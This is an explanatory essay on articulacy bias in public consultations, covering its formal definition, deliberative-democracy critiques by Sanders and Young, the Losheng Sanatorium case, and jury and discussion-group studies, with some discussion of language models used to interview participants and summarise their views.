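# Articulacy bias in eliciting reasons and values from the public

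## What articulacy bias is and where it can enter

Articulacy bias occurs when differences in people's skill with words, rather than in what they think, affect how faithfully a public consultation records their views or how much they influence its result. It can arise wherever organisers ask members of the public to explain themselves, such as in a citizens' assembly, a council's call for comments on a building plan, or a survey with a blank box under "Why?". AI researchers have also run such consultations to work out how a chatbot should respond to questions about, for example, abortion or a difficult child.

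Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state their preferences, reasons or values. In a choosing task, people pick, rank or vote on answers that someone has already written. In a composing task, they answer in their own words, and articulacy matters most in these tasks. Articulacy here means the ability to put what one thinks or cares about into words that count as clear and reasonable within the process and to its readers. The definition includes readers because a person can be quick and persuasive at home and still write something that a civil servant skims past.

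Political theorists discuss articulacy bias under other names, mainly unequal deliberative capacity and internal exclusion; "articulacy bias" itself is not an established term. Deliberation is discussion in which people give each other reasons before a decision or a final poll. Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, explains internal exclusion, an idea from the philosopher Iris Marion Young: some people are admitted to the discussion, but unstated expectations about proper speech lower the value of what they say. Young, like Lynn Sanders before her, used this to object to deliberation as its defenders then conceived it.

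The label only loosely matches the older terms. If a committee ignores a woman because she is a woman, that is internal exclusion but not articulacy bias, because it happens however well she speaks. Someone who fills in a web form alone cannot be shut out of a discussion, but the people who read the form may still misjudge it. Unequal capacity is a fact about the participants, and a process could in principle be designed so that the inequality made no difference. In *Inequality is Always in the Room*, Lupia and Norton (2017) raise the general worry about deliberation, which is whether people can express their visions of the common good on equal terms, even where the procedure looks equal.

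### The definition in symbols

Write *v* for a person's view and *a* for their articulacy. The view includes the reasons the person actually has, for a cause explained below. The record is the text that stands for the person in later steps, whoever wrote it. Fidelity, *F*, is how well the record matches what the person thinks, tested by something other than the record itself. Influence, *I*, is how far the final result moves towards the person's view because that person took part. If *R₁* is the result with them, *R₀* the result without them, and *d* some measure of distance, then

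*I = d(R₀, v) − d(R₁, v)*

A process has articulacy bias if, for some view *v* and two levels of articulacy *a₁* and *a₂*,

*E[F | v, a₁] ≠ E[F | v, a₂]*  or  *E[I | v, a₁] ≠ E[I | v, a₂]*

where *E* is the expected value, the average over many such people. In words: take people who hold the same view, and see whether the more articulate among them can expect a more faithful record or a larger effect on the outcome. (The definition would also catch a process that favoured the tongue-tied, though nobody seems to be worried about that one.)

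Holding *v* fixed matters because totals alone can't show whether a process is biased. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people hold view A and 50 hold view B, and that the process correctly records the views of nine in ten articulate people and five in ten inarticulate people, dropping the rest as unclear. If 25 people on each side are articulate, the organisers end up with 35 records for A and 35 for B. The process is biased, because it drops half of the inarticulate people and only a tenth of the articulate, but the totals don't show this because both sides lose the same number. Now suppose that 40 of the people who hold A are articulate, but only 10 of those who hold B. The count becomes 41 to 29, and an evenly divided public appears to have a 59 per cent majority for A. A difference between the recorded views of graduates and non-graduates would not prove bias, because the two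 groups may simply disagree.

The reasons have to count as part of *v* because most defenders of deliberation would say that a person who gives a good argument ought to move the result more than a person who gives none. That is fair if the second person has no argument, but much less fair if both have the same argument and only one of them can put it in writing.

A harder problem with *v* is that many people may have no single view for a record to match. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most people answer survey questions from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment, and noted how often people change their answers when asked the same question again. The definition still works if *v* stands for the spread of considerations a person would bring up if asked many times, but fidelity is then harder to measure, because a record could match what someone thought on one day without capturing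 that spread.

### Two participants and five steps

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked Americans what a chatbot should consider when it answers a contentious question. One of their questions came from a worried parent whose ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. Imagine two people, Joan and Derek, who get this question in some consultation. Joan writes 120 words:

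> The chatbot should first advise the parent to sit down with the boy and calmly ask what is going on, before turning to punishments or screen limits. A ten-year-old boy who avoids his homework usually has a reason, and the parent may not know it yet. He may find the work too hard, or he may be unhappy at school and feel better at the computer. If the parent takes the computer away before knowing the cause, the boy learns to hide things, and the homework still does not get done. Rules may come afterwards, but they should follow from what the parent has found out, because a child who feels heard will often keep them.

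Derek writes six: "Ask what's up with him first."

In this example, Derek and Joan hold the same view. Derek had all of Joan's reasons before he sat down, and he would agree with every sentence of her answer if he heard it read aloud. His view has to pass through five steps to reach the final result: taking part, answering, being understood, being written down and being weighed.

Derek could easily have dropped out before he wrote anything. If he reads in the invitation that participants will explain their values in writing, he may decide that the exercise is meant for other people. He then has no influence on the results and leaves no record, so a study of only those who finished will miss him. Joan risks less, perhaps only a free evening. Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, quotes the political scientist Sidney Verba's argument for opinion surveys, that answering one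 requires no resources, an advantage that is partly lost when people have to compose their answers.

At the answering step, Derek does not express his reasons. Joan's answer can also misrepresent her views, though this is easy to miss. Fluent writers sometimes go beyond what they think, and she may have included her remark about boys learning to hide things mainly because it suited the paragraph.

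When somebody then reads the two answers, Joan's is hard to misread, but Derek's could mean that the parent should talk to the boy, that the chatbot should ask the parent for more details before advising, or that something is wrong with the child and a doctor should see him. Readers also react to how an answer is worded. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, explains this through registers, the varieties of language that belong to particular settings. In his example from academic English, "how quickly cracks grow in glass" counts as a proper term only once it becomes "glass crack growth rate". Institutions that consult the public have registers too, and Sharoff argues that officials may disregard a contribution because it breaks the conventions they expect.

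Bias can enter when answers are recorded. A clerk or a piece of software has to shorten what Joan said, and a summary such as "prefers talking to discipline" would lose her sentence about rules coming afterwards, which is half of her position. Derek's words need no shortening, but the summariser may drop them as too thin to use, or pad them with reasons that he never gave and might not hold.

Finally, the organisers weigh the records. If they count each person once, Joan and Derek have equal influence, provided both records are right. If they ask other participants to rate the statements, or pick passages to quote in the final report, Joan's paragraph has a good chance of being rated highly or quoted, and Derek's line has very little. A process can therefore represent both of them faithfully and still give them unequal influence. Software that files Derek's line under the wrong heading may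 also give him plenty of influence, but in favour of a view he does not hold.

### Why an answer is short

A reader can't tell why an answer on a form is only six words long. The writer may have no formed view, may have one but not want to share it, or may want to share it but be unable to find the words. Only the third case produces articulacy bias.

Zaller and Feldman were writing more or less about people with no formed view. There is nothing further to record from them, and an interviewer who presses them for reasons will probably get ones made up on the spot.

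Unwillingness to state a view looks the same in survey data as inability to put one into words, but Berinsky found a way to estimate it. The 1992 National Election Study asked Americans whether the federal government should act to integrate schools racially or leave the matter alone. The question first asked whether they had been concerned enough to favour a side, which let them decline to choose, and 35.3 per cent gave no opinion. Berinsky estimated two equations together, one for whether a person offers an opinion and one for what the opinion is, and examined the correlation between the unmeasured factors in the two. A correlation of zero would have meant that, after accounting for measured characteristics, the decision to answer was unrelated to the position taken. The correlation was positive and almost three times its standard error, meaning that people inclined to answer were also inclined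 to support integration. Berinsky concluded that some opponents were saying "don't know" to conceal their view. This is an inference from a statistical model, but the same method predicted the racially charged New York mayoral election of 1989 better than the raw pre-election polls did. These opponents knew what they thought and could have said it in one sentence, so help with wording would not have led them to answer, though privacy might have.

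In practice the causes are hard to separate. In the subtitle of *Don't know responses in surveys*, Kerwin, Beatty and colleagues (1998) have a respondent ask whether what they know is what the researcher wants, and whether they want the researcher to have it. The second question reflects reticence. The first is closer to Derek's problem, because a person can have a view but doubt that it belongs on the form.

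Some of the difficulty also comes from the subject rather than the speaker. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) looks at texts, among them a horror story and a company press release, whose appeal is only partly explained by the criteria people can state. One explanation it considers is what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge: norms that a group shares, that people feel more than they state, and that change too often for anyone to put into words. Suppose Joan and Derek both sense that a certain tone would be wrong with this boy, but neither can say why. Because the process loses that judgment from both of them, the loss is a weakness of asking for reasons but not a case of articulacy bias.

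What remains is difficulty that some people have and others do not, and it has several sources which are worth keeping apart:

- Schooling gives practice in setting out a claim with its grounds, and also in reading the question. Sharoff reports that in a test on documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations, between 92 and 96 per cent of the sentences needed simplifying for readers such as migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities.
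- First language and dialect matter separately from schooling. A surgeon who moved country at forty may reason very well and write stiffly, and a dialect speaker may write fluently in a form that readers take for carelessness.
- Familiarity with interviews is knowledge of what the asker is after. Someone who has sat through job interviews and customer panels knows that "What matters to you here?" calls for a paragraph.
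- Confidence decides whether a person thinks the paragraph worth writing.
- Disability can affect speech, writing, memory or concentration, often without touching the view at all.

These problems overlap, and Derek may have three of them at once. But they need different remedies, because a translator won't make someone more confident and encouragement won't help a man who cannot hold a pen. An organiser who groups them all under "education" will choose the wrong remedy about half the time.

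### Why ask for reasons, and where a language model comes in

Asking people to vote would avoid all this, but some designers of rules for AI behaviour think that votes tell them too little. Klingefjord and colleagues make the case at length. In an earlier consultation, where people posted short comments and voted on each other's, they found "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing" among the supposedly shared values. An upvote on either doesn't show what the voter cares about, and neither helps a chatbot with the homework question. They also object that votes leave out context, since a value that suits a single person in a city may not suit a family of twelve, and that votes fix people's values at a moment when those people might still learn something. So they ask for the criteria a person uses in making a choice, excluding the merely practical ones, and they want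 a process that combines the inclusiveness of voting with what they call the "articulacy and specificity" of court decisions. That is a demanding standard for the public, since by their own account people who are asked about their values usually answer with goals, norms, rules or slogans.

Their answer is to have a language model, an AI system trained on text, conduct the interview, and 97 per cent of their participants reached a written statement of a value. A model could be used at each of the five points. Before anyone takes part, it can put the invitation into plain words; one project that Sharoff describes turned a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" into one about how long babies were expected to live. While Derek is answering, it can ask him when he last dealt with a boy like this, or whom he admires as a parent and what that person would look out for. It can recast a story as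 an argument to help readers understand him. It can write his record for him, and it can group, summarise or rank the records when the organisers weigh them.

Each of these can also go wrong. In a survey of 1,850 Germans that Sharoff reports, people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, so the plain invitation may attract some participants but lose others by mentioning a chatbot. Sharoff also warns that models learn to summarise largely from formal texts such as news articles and government reports. He describes a plausible scenario, not a finding, in which a council that uses a model to summarise public comments ends up favouring the formally educated. His nearest evidence comes from a different task, in which six models predicted people's policy choices more accurately for participants who were college-educated, younger and liberal. Even though the tasks differ,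 a model that predicts Joan's choices more accurately than Derek's is poorly suited to filling in what Derek left out.

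## The objection that asking for reasons favours the already advantaged

Political theorists were arguing about people like Derek long before anyone proposed having a language model run a consultation. They disagreed about deliberative democracy, the view that citizens should settle public questions by giving each other reasons as well as by voting. *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* (Pottle, 2025) describes an account of equality that is influential among defenders of this view, in which each speaker's influence should match the strength of their reasons. A cleaner with a good argument should therefore have more influence than a banker with a bad one. Critics doubt that the cleaner's argument would gain that influence in practice.

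The force of this objection depends largely on what counts as giving a reason. Bächtiger and Beste list the standards of what they call "old" deliberation: rational argument, listening, reflection, respect, and a sincere effort to understand other people instead of outmanoeuvring them. The critics object mainly to the first of these, and schooling has little to do with the other four.

### Sanders's argument in steps

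Lynn Sanders published "Against Deliberation" in 1997. Levine, who discussed the essay with a class in civic studies, quotes its main passages, and Wu (吳, 2022), in *論審議的多元溝通模式*, an article about which kinds of speech deliberation should admit, summarises the evidence behind them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Defenders of deliberation ask citizens for a certain kind of talk: rational, contained and directed at a shared problem.
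2. Some citizens are better than others at putting their arguments in that form.
3. Those who are worse at it mostly belong to groups that already have less power, such as women, ethnic minorities and the poor.
4. Listeners may also ignore some people however good their reasons are and however well they express them.
5. Better arguments and better rules for arguing do not cure this, because prejudice does not enter a discussion as an argument that someone could rebut.
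6. A discussion is democratic only if the people in it have something like an equal chance of affecting the result.

*Conclusion:* in an unequal society, asking citizens to deliberate can make politics less democratic.

The sixth premise is not in the passages that Levine quotes, but the argument needs it, and few deliberative democrats would want to reject it. The second is hard to deny. The third is a factual claim that Sanders based on studies of juries and classrooms, so it is only as good as those studies and others like them. The fifth is the boldest. Sanders called prejudice and privilege "too sneaky, invisible, and pernicious for that reasonable process", by which she meant trading good reasons for bad ones. That seems right about reasons, but a bit too sweeping about rules. A chair who notices that nobody has answered the woman by the window can stop the meeting and ask someone to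 answer her, though the chair can't make them take her seriously.

Sanders's alternative was testimony, in which people describe their own perspective without having to search for common ground or offer a solution. At a meeting about a bus route, a man might say that he waits forty minutes in the rain with his mother, who uses a wheelchair, and sit down without proposing anything. Under the rules of argument, somebody would ask him what he proposes. Sanders thought that argument and testimony both had a place in a democracy, but that speakers need to be on a more equal footing before deliberation can work, which is the reason for letting testimony come first.

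### Young on being present and unheard

Iris Marion Young's *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), which Wu reports at length, distinguishes internal exclusion from external exclusion, which keeps people away from the meeting. Organisers can do much to reduce external exclusion by paying for fares and hotel rooms.

Young traced much of internal exclusion to a narrow idea of argument as an orderly chain of reasoning from premises to a conclusion. People who accept only this kind of speech also tend to expect speakers to be dispassionate, orderly and articulate. By "articulate" Young meant making logical connections explicit, which educated people have usually had more practice in. Scudder (2015) groups Young and Sanders together as critics of the means of deliberation. Both held that a rule of "rational argument only" looks neutral but favours people in power, including white men, over groups that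 rely more on emotional speech or rhetoric.

Young wanted to add three forms of political speech to argument. One of them, greeting, covers the handshakes, names, courtesies and small talk people use to acknowledge each other before they disagree. It carries no information about the issue, but Young thought that discussions usually fail without it. She thought it was missing from the American debate over welfare reform between 1992 and 1996, in which many speakers referred to poor single mothers only in the third person, as a problem to be solved by changing their behaviour.

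Rhetoric, the second form, includes emotional tone, jokes, metaphors and banners, as well as fitting a claim to a particular audience. Young saw it as compatible with argument, because a speaker who uses rhetoric well still has an argument but delivers it in a way that makes that audience want to hear it.

The third is narrative, the stories people tell in political discussion to make a point. Young thought values in particular often have to be explained through a story, because people can rarely derive them from premises everyone shares. An indigenous hunter may struggle to argue from general principles that he should be free to hunt as his grandparents did, but he can explain where the practice comes from and what it means to his community. An outsider who hears this may understand for the first time what the dispute is about.

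Young still expected participants to stay open to changing their minds, avoid degrading language, and try to persuade others that what they want is just.

### Two objections under one name

Sanders and Young both combine the complaint that listeners discount some speakers with the complaint that some people cannot put their view into the expected form. These complaints need different evidence and different remedies, and two imagined changes can separate them. If an audience would react differently to the same words from a different speaker, it is discounting someone. If it would react differently when the same speaker put the same view in other words, the wording made the difference. Only the complaint about wording describes articulacy bias. Sanders makes it in her second and third premises, while her fourth and fifth are about discounting.

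On discounting, Lupia and Norton point out that people notice a speaker's race, sex, age and clothes before the speaker says anything, including the Rolex that a man forgot to take off when he dressed down for the evening. The room matters too, since a person with a criminal record and a police officer experience walking into a public building differently. On wording, they argue that people who are more skilled at using language to gain influence will sway the others, unless the others watch out for this or the rules correct for it.

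Emotional speech is an awkward case for the swap test. Suppose a committee stops listening to a man because his voice shakes with anger. The test counts this as a problem of wording, because the committee would have listened if he had spoken calmly, but one might reasonably blame the committee. So when people say that someone "cannot" word a view in the expected form, the remedy may be for the audience to change its expectations.

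Suppose a council collects comments through a web form and deletes the names before anyone reads them. The complaint about discounting then loses most of its force, because readers can't see the writers or hear their accents. It keeps some force because spelling, dialect or a remark about night shifts can let a reader guess who is writing. This is an inference, since Lupia and Norton write about face-to-face discussion and report no experiment with anonymous forms.

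The objection about wording still applies to written forms, and may be stronger there, because Derek can't shrug or point on a form and nobody will ask him what he means. Readers can also criticise a written text on the same grounds as a speech. Wu describes Lin Jinlian, the head of a kindergarten in the Taiwanese city of Taichung, who spent years fighting a redevelopment plan that would demolish the kindergarten and posted about his case online. One Facebook commentator complained that the posts were illogical and emotional and offered no evidence, and asked whether rational discussion was really so hard. Lin was not anonymous, and the commentator also questioned his motives, but a reader could make the same complaint about logic against an unsigned text.

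Anonymity can also weaken an argument that depends on who is making it. Lupia and Norton recall that Sojourner Truth, who had been born into slavery, changed a debate by standing before an audience as a Black woman and asking whether she wasn't a woman. Her appearance was part of the argument, and an organiser who removes everything that might prejudice readers will also remove that part.

### The Losheng Sanatorium

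The Japanese colonial government of Taiwan opened the Losheng Sanatorium in 1930 to confine people with Hansen's disease, or leprosy. Jhong (2007), a thesis on the later protests, recounts that the police and the military helped to bring patients in by force, and that stigma kept many of them from going home even after compulsory isolation ended in 1962. By then the sanatorium was the only home they had. In 1994 the authorities chose its grounds for a metro depot without consulting the residents. The health department promised them houses of one or two storeys, but in 2002 the sanatorium announced that they would instead live in an eight-storey hospital, on the fifth floor and above of its rear block.

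Wu uses Losheng as her first example of internal exclusion. Government agencies invited residents' representatives to consultation meetings and gave them time to speak. The residents wanted to get the old landscape back, to go on living where they were, and to receive care in their old age. Wu writes that most of these elderly people did not present their demands as ordered argument, so their needs attracted little public concern and had little effect on the government's decisions about rebuilding.

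The first part of this fits Young's description exactly, because the residents were present, had their turn, and changed very little. The causal link implied by "and so" is much less certain. Wu cites no minutes of the meetings or interviews with the officials who attended them. There is also an obvious rival explanation, since the authorities had chosen the site before they consulted anyone and eloquence might not have helped.

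A later complaint also counts against the explanation based on wording. Hioe (2019) reported that demonstrators that year objected that a new pedestrian overpass at the sanatorium lacked the lift and ramp that residents with trouble walking would need, and that the consultation sessions treated residents as a rubber stamp. A resident can say "I can't climb those stairs" without an ordered argument. If officials heard that and built the overpass anyway, the problem was that they didn't care enough or that the residents had no way to make them care.

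Wu's view also has some support. In 2004 medical students moved into the sanatorium, listened to the residents and, according to Jhong, campaigned with them on grounds of heritage and human rights, which are terms that officials know how to process. The authorities had already torn down some of the buildings by 2008, but they listed the site as a historic building and cultural landscape in 2014 and decided in 2017 to restore it. A plan approved by the cabinet in 2021, and quoted in a report by Taiwan's official watchdog, the Control Yuan, describes the siting of the depot as an error and says that the residents lost their human rights a second time. The new wording may have helped, but the students also brought protests, press attention and years of persistence. Because nobody can now tell how much of the result was due to the wording, Losheng is rather weak evidence of articulacy bias, though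 it illustrates internal exclusion well.

### Would other kinds of speech help?

Young's own answer was to let people speak in more ways, but these may need skill too. Wu agrees with the political scientist Michael Neblo that supporters of rhetoric underestimate how badly less educated people would fare at it against the educated and powerful. She guesses that fewer people are good at rhetoric than at argument, and that most of those who are good at rhetoric are also good at argument. She doubts that Lin or the Losheng residents would have gained much from rhetoric.

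She has more hope for narrative, since nearly everyone tells stories, whatever their schooling. She cites the sociologist Fan Yun's study of an ethnic dialogue workshop in Taiwan, where women told stories more often than men did, and Hakka and indigenous participants more often than members of other groups. The study shows that people tell stories when they are allowed to, but not that anyone acts on them.

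To count in a consultation, a story must make a point, according to Young, and Wu adds that it must be relevant to the issue, because listeners will lose patience if people wander through their life histories. So the teller has to know which part of the story the organisers need, put it where they will notice it, and leave out the rest. Many people with little schooling do this very well, but it is a skill, and a person who has often dealt with officials is likely to have more of it. Wu more or less concedes this when she says that some tellers drift and that trained interviewers can help to organise what they say.

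When an interviewer organises someone's story, the inequality can reappear in the record. *樂生故事* ("Tales of Happy Life"), a thesis on how different people told the story of Losheng, argues that activists described the residents in the ready-made language of social movements, which limited what readers could learn about them. Its author also collected oral histories meant to let residents speak for themselves, and concluded that even these were still constrained by ideology and language. Wu, following the political scientists André Bächtiger and John Parkinson, wants organisers to check the reworked version with the person who told the story. This is sensible, but someone who struggled to tell the story may also struggle to say what is wrong with a fluent version of it.

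The order of speaking can also disadvantage people who argue badly. Bächtiger and several colleagues proposed in 2010 that stories and rhetoric belong to the early stages of deliberation, and that participants should later turn what they have learned into standard arguments. Wu at first agreed, but changed her mind after a reviewer of her article objected that people who argue badly would then drop out when the decision was made. Any plan to put testimony before argument carries the same risk. If people testify in the morning and only arguments count in the afternoon, the man from the bus stop will have spoken but will have no part in the decision.

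Accepting more forms of contribution may also put other people off. Wu reports research in which participants who disliked emotional discussion felt cut off from the group and soon left. On balance, admitting stories probably narrows the gap for many people, but there is no good reason to expect it to close the gap.

### Teaching, spokespeople and better design

If people lack the skill to give reasons, perhaps organisers can teach it. Sanders anticipated this and replied that spending time and money on teaching people to give better reasons leaves the most serious problem unsolved, because listeners will still ignore some of those people. This is a good reply about discounting, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to word their views. A course in public speaking might help Derek a great deal, though it would have to be long and would make him sound more like the people who already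 run the meetings.

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who defend deliberation, suggested in 1996 that disadvantaged groups could find representatives with the skills to speak for them. Wu doubts that this works in practice. Elected politicians need votes, so they tend to stay close to majority opinion. In Lin's long dispute, few councillors or legislators took up his cause, and the civic groups that did had no political power. A spokesperson also chooses the words, which may not faithfully express what the group thinks.

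Better design looks more promising. In a well-run citizens' forum, a facilitator balances speaking time, and participants get reading material and can question experts. Some studies of such forums find that women and less educated people give reasons about as well as anyone else, which counts against Sanders's third premise. Wu answers that this holds only in good conditions, and that nobody facilitates ordinary public argument about a kindergarten. She is right about ordinary politics, but her answer is weaker for an organised consultation, because the organisers set the conditions. They can hire a facilitator if they have the money, though they usually haven't done so when the consultation is a web form.

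### Would a vote be fairer?

An organiser could hold a vote instead of asking for reasons, which would count Derek and Joan equally, though someone would still have to write the options on the ballot. Pottle cites the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that equal votes do not make up for an unequal say in the discussion beforehand. When a group has little say in that discussion, other voters hear less about its interests and are less likely to advance them.

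This shows that inequality affects votes too, but not that votes are as unequal as a process that asks for reasons. Unequal voice beforehand affects both, and asking people to compose their reasons adds a hurdle that voting does not. The hurdle might be justified because it comes with the chance to say something the options do not cover, or to raise a claim that deserves more weight than the number of people behind it would give it. In a referendum on the metro depot, the residents of Losheng would have had their preference recorded perfectly and still lost, because commuters would have outnumbered them many times over.

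Levine defends reason-giving on different grounds. He takes Sanders's worries seriously, and he and Rose Marie Nierras found that many activists from the Global South felt them acutely. But he also thinks that never having to explain oneself is a mark of privilege. Autocrats say "because I said so", and ordinary people have long demanded reasons from authorities who try to avoid giving them. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* opens with a case of this kind. When President George W. Bush prepared to attack Iraq, he and his advisers recognised that they had to justify the decision to the American people and the world.

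In Levine's examples, however, the public asks for reasons and the powerful have to give them, whereas a consultation that requires reasons from participants makes the public give them. His point is a strong argument for making metro planners explain why the depot had to go on the sanatorium's grounds, but a much weaker one for making elderly patients explain why they would like to stay in their homes.

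### The vocabulary people are given

Pottle thinks all of this starts too late, because the inequality is already present in the concepts people bring with them. He builds on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's distinction between two kinds of injustice. In testimonial injustice, listeners discount what someone says because they are prejudiced against people like the speaker. In hermeneutic injustice, a community's shared concepts fit some people's experience badly because those people had little part in shaping them.

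People inherit most of their concepts. When a concept fits their experience badly, they complain, and if others listen, the community gradually revises it. But if one group's complaints regularly go unheard, the revision stops. The concept still works well enough for everybody else, so they have no reason to notice the problem.

Pottle's main example is criminal punishment. Opponents of the death penalty in the United States have won people over by pointing out that courts sometimes condemn the innocent, without challenging the assumption that the guilty deserve to suffer. A former prisoner who wants to question imprisonment itself has to make her case in terms set by people outside prison, to an audience that takes prisons for granted. Even if her listeners follow every rule of fair discussion, she will have a harder time than someone who wants longer sentences. Pottle partly blames the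 news business, because outlets that depend on advertisers and subscribers have reason to cater to wealthier, whiter audiences. Most of his remedies also concern the news business, such as grants for non-profit news.

The argument is persuasive, but it is about something slightly different from articulacy bias, which is a difference between people who hold the same view. Pottle's inequality is between views, and it makes things harder for everyone who shares the former prisoner's opinion, including professors. A consultation could have this fault even if it were free of articulacy bias. The two probably make each other worse, though, because people with no familiar phrase for what they think have to find their own words, which takes more skill than using a phrase everybody already knows.

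It also makes some of the other replies look less generous. Helping people to speak in the accepted form usually means giving them the accepted terms, and Pottle warns that marginalised speakers may make themselves understood only by using concepts that do not reflect their experience. He favours some changes to the discussion itself, including room for anecdote and emotion, and separate meetings for disadvantaged groups before everyone meets, but he doubts that these would be enough. It is unclear how far he is right about consultations, because his evidence comes mostly from news and national politics, and passengers may already have all the concepts they need to argue about a bus route.

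### What the objection predicts

Each version of the objection has testable consequences. Here, "the gap" means the difference in influence between better-off and worse-off people who hold the same view.

| Change to the process | If listeners discount speakers | If people cannot word their view as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hide who is speaking and keep the words | The gap shrinks | The gap stays |
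| Keep the speaker known and improve the wording | The gap mostly stays | The gap shrinks |
| Replace writing with a choice between ready-made answers, and count each person once | The gap disappears | The gap disappears |
| Accept stories as well as arguments | The gap mostly stays | The gap shrinks, unless storytelling needs the same skills |

The first two rows can distinguish between the two explanations, but the third cannot, so getting a fairer result by replacing reasons with votes would not show what had been wrong before. If Pottle's argument is right, help with wording should also do less for people whose opinions have no familiar vocabulary, even if they get as much help as everyone else.

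A useful study would have to find out separately what participants thought and track what happened to those views. Asking whether they agreed at the end would not be enough because, as Lupia and Norton point out, a real shared understanding can look exactly like an agreement that people accepted because they were tired, afraid or needed to get home. If people with little schooling, writing alone and without help, left records as faithful as those of graduates who shared their views, and influenced the result as much, the complaint about wording would be false of that process, even if it were true of Losheng.

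## Who speaks and who persuades in discussion groups

Researchers have studied whether advantaged members dominate discussion groups since the 1950s, and the early studies gave critics such as Sanders much of their evidence. But a person can dominate a group by taking a large share of the talk, by giving better reasons than anyone else, or by changing what the others finally think. These don't always go together, and someone who speaks once may persuade more people than someone who talks for half an hour.

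Hardly any of these studies measured articulacy itself. They recorded sex, race, income and schooling, which are easier to record. Schooling is the closest of these to articulacy. A gap between men and women, or between white people and others, could just as well come from listeners' prejudice as from differences in articulacy.

### What the jury studies found

Researchers have studied who speaks in juries because jurors are strangers from different backgrounds who have to talk until they reach a verdict. Courts almost never let researchers listen to real juries, so much of the evidence comes from mock juries, in which people hear a case and deliberate for a study. One of the best-known of these studies is by Strodtbeck, James and Hawkins (1957). *Assessing the Difference Critique of Deliberation* (Hickerson and Gastil, 2008) reports its main result, that high-status men were more likely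 to talk and that men asked more questions and gave more answers than women did.

Alice Siu, deputy director of Stanford University's Center for Deliberative Democracy, reviews the rest of this work in an essay for *The Prospects & Limits of Deliberative Democracy*, a 2017 journal issue edited by Fishkin and Mansbridge. Strodtbeck and his colleagues also found that a juror's occupation and income were related to the chance of becoming foreperson, the juror who chairs the discussion. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington's *Inside the Jury* (1983) found that more educated jurors talked more and raised legal and factual issues more often, but contributed only marginally more facts. So even in the studies that critics rely on, jurors differed considerably more in how much they talked than in the content they contributed.

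Siu cites Sanders for the finding that jurors who made more remarks had more influence on the others. This correlation may not mean that talking more makes a juror more persuasive. A juror who has noticed something important in the evidence will probably talk more and persuade more as a result.

There is also a limit to how much influence the talkers could have had. In both real and mock juries, according to Gastil, Burkhalter and Black (2007), in *Do Juries Deliberate?*, the final verdict is the one that most jurors favoured before they started talking in about 90 per cent of cases. If so, eloquence rarely reverses a verdict, whoever has it. (It may do more where a jury has to agree on a sum of money, because there an argument can move the result a little without overturning it.)

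In a later study, York and Cornwell (2006) asked real jurors whom they had found influential. As Hickerson and Gastil describe the results, jurors named women as often as men but were more likely to name people who seemed upper-class. York and Cornwell attributed the class difference to a general expectation that such people would be competent. If they are right, jurors were judging the speaker rather than the speech, and the finding supports the complaint that listeners discount some people more than it supports the complaint about wording. The study also measured perceived influence, which may differ from actual influence.

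### Asking real jurors how it went

Hickerson and Gastil tested the objection that deliberation shuts out women and people of lower status. They sent surveys before and after jury service to 3,312 people called to serve at two courthouses in the Seattle area in 2004. They reasoned that if the objection were right, women and lower-status jurors would come away less satisfied. The jurors rated the experience as a whole, their treatment by fellow jurors, the quality of the deliberation, and the verdict.

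Sex, race, age, education and employment had no significant direct effect on any of the four ratings. All the variables together, including the type of case and the balance of men and women on the jury, explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in each rating. Jurors rated their treatment by fellow jurors 4.16 out of 5 on average. Most jurors of both sexes reported feeling emotions during the trial (83 per cent of women and 74 per cent of men), which counts against the idea that a jury has no room for feeling.

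This is a large study of real decisions, but it did not measure any of the three outcomes. The judges restricted what the researchers could ask about the jury room because they feared that lawyers would use the answers to challenge verdicts, so nobody knows how much each juror spoke, what reasons they gave or whether they changed anyone's mind. Jurors who expect to be ignored, and are then ignored politely, may still give the other jurors top ratings. Hickerson and Gastil discuss a similar worry and think it unlikely that people would misjudge something as concrete as how others treated them. They may be right, but jurors can be treated well and still have no influence.

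### Changing the rule and the number of women

A better way to find out what causes a gap is to change the conditions and see whether the gap changes. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) used this approach to study the gap between men and women in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*. They brought people together at two sites in the United States and, according to an account published by the Social Science Research Council, randomly assigned them to groups of five. They varied the number of women in each group and whether the group had to decide by majority or unanimously.

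Overall, women had substantially less voice and authority (how influential a member seemed) than men. But the gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to be unanimous, and in groups with many women that decided by majority. The likely reason is that four men don't need the one woman's agreement under majority rule, but do under unanimity. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant (2014) examined what happened while people spoke. Outnumbered women in majority-rule groups had a negative balance of interruptions, and then seemed less influential to themselves and others. The balance was positive under unanimity or when there were many women.

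The researchers assigned people at random, so the women in the different kinds of group were, on average, equally good with words. Women's skill alone therefore can't explain a gap that appears under one voting rule and not another. The experiment is good evidence that groups treat some members unequally, but rather poor evidence for articulacy bias. It also shows that a convenor can reduce the inequality by changing the voting rule, without teaching anybody to speak.

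### Who states a preference, and who hears it repeated

*Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* (Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg, 2025) uses recordings from a mock-jury experiment that other researchers ran in Phoenix, Arizona, between 1999 and 2001. Unlike most studies of discussion, it has an independent record of what participants thought before they spoke. Each participant watched and read about a company that had harmed someone, then privately wrote down how severely it should be punished, either in dollars or on a rating scale. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to juries of six. Each jury chose a foreperson and had up to 30 minutes to reach a unanimous decision.

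Elder and her colleagues had usable transcripts from 407 juries. The tapes didn't identify the speakers, so research assistants matched voices to questionnaires using clues such as the speaker's sex and stated preferences. The matches were good enough to study individual speech in 147 juries, with 767 people. Matching must have been hardest for people who never stated a preference, though the researchers found no racial difference in the success rate.

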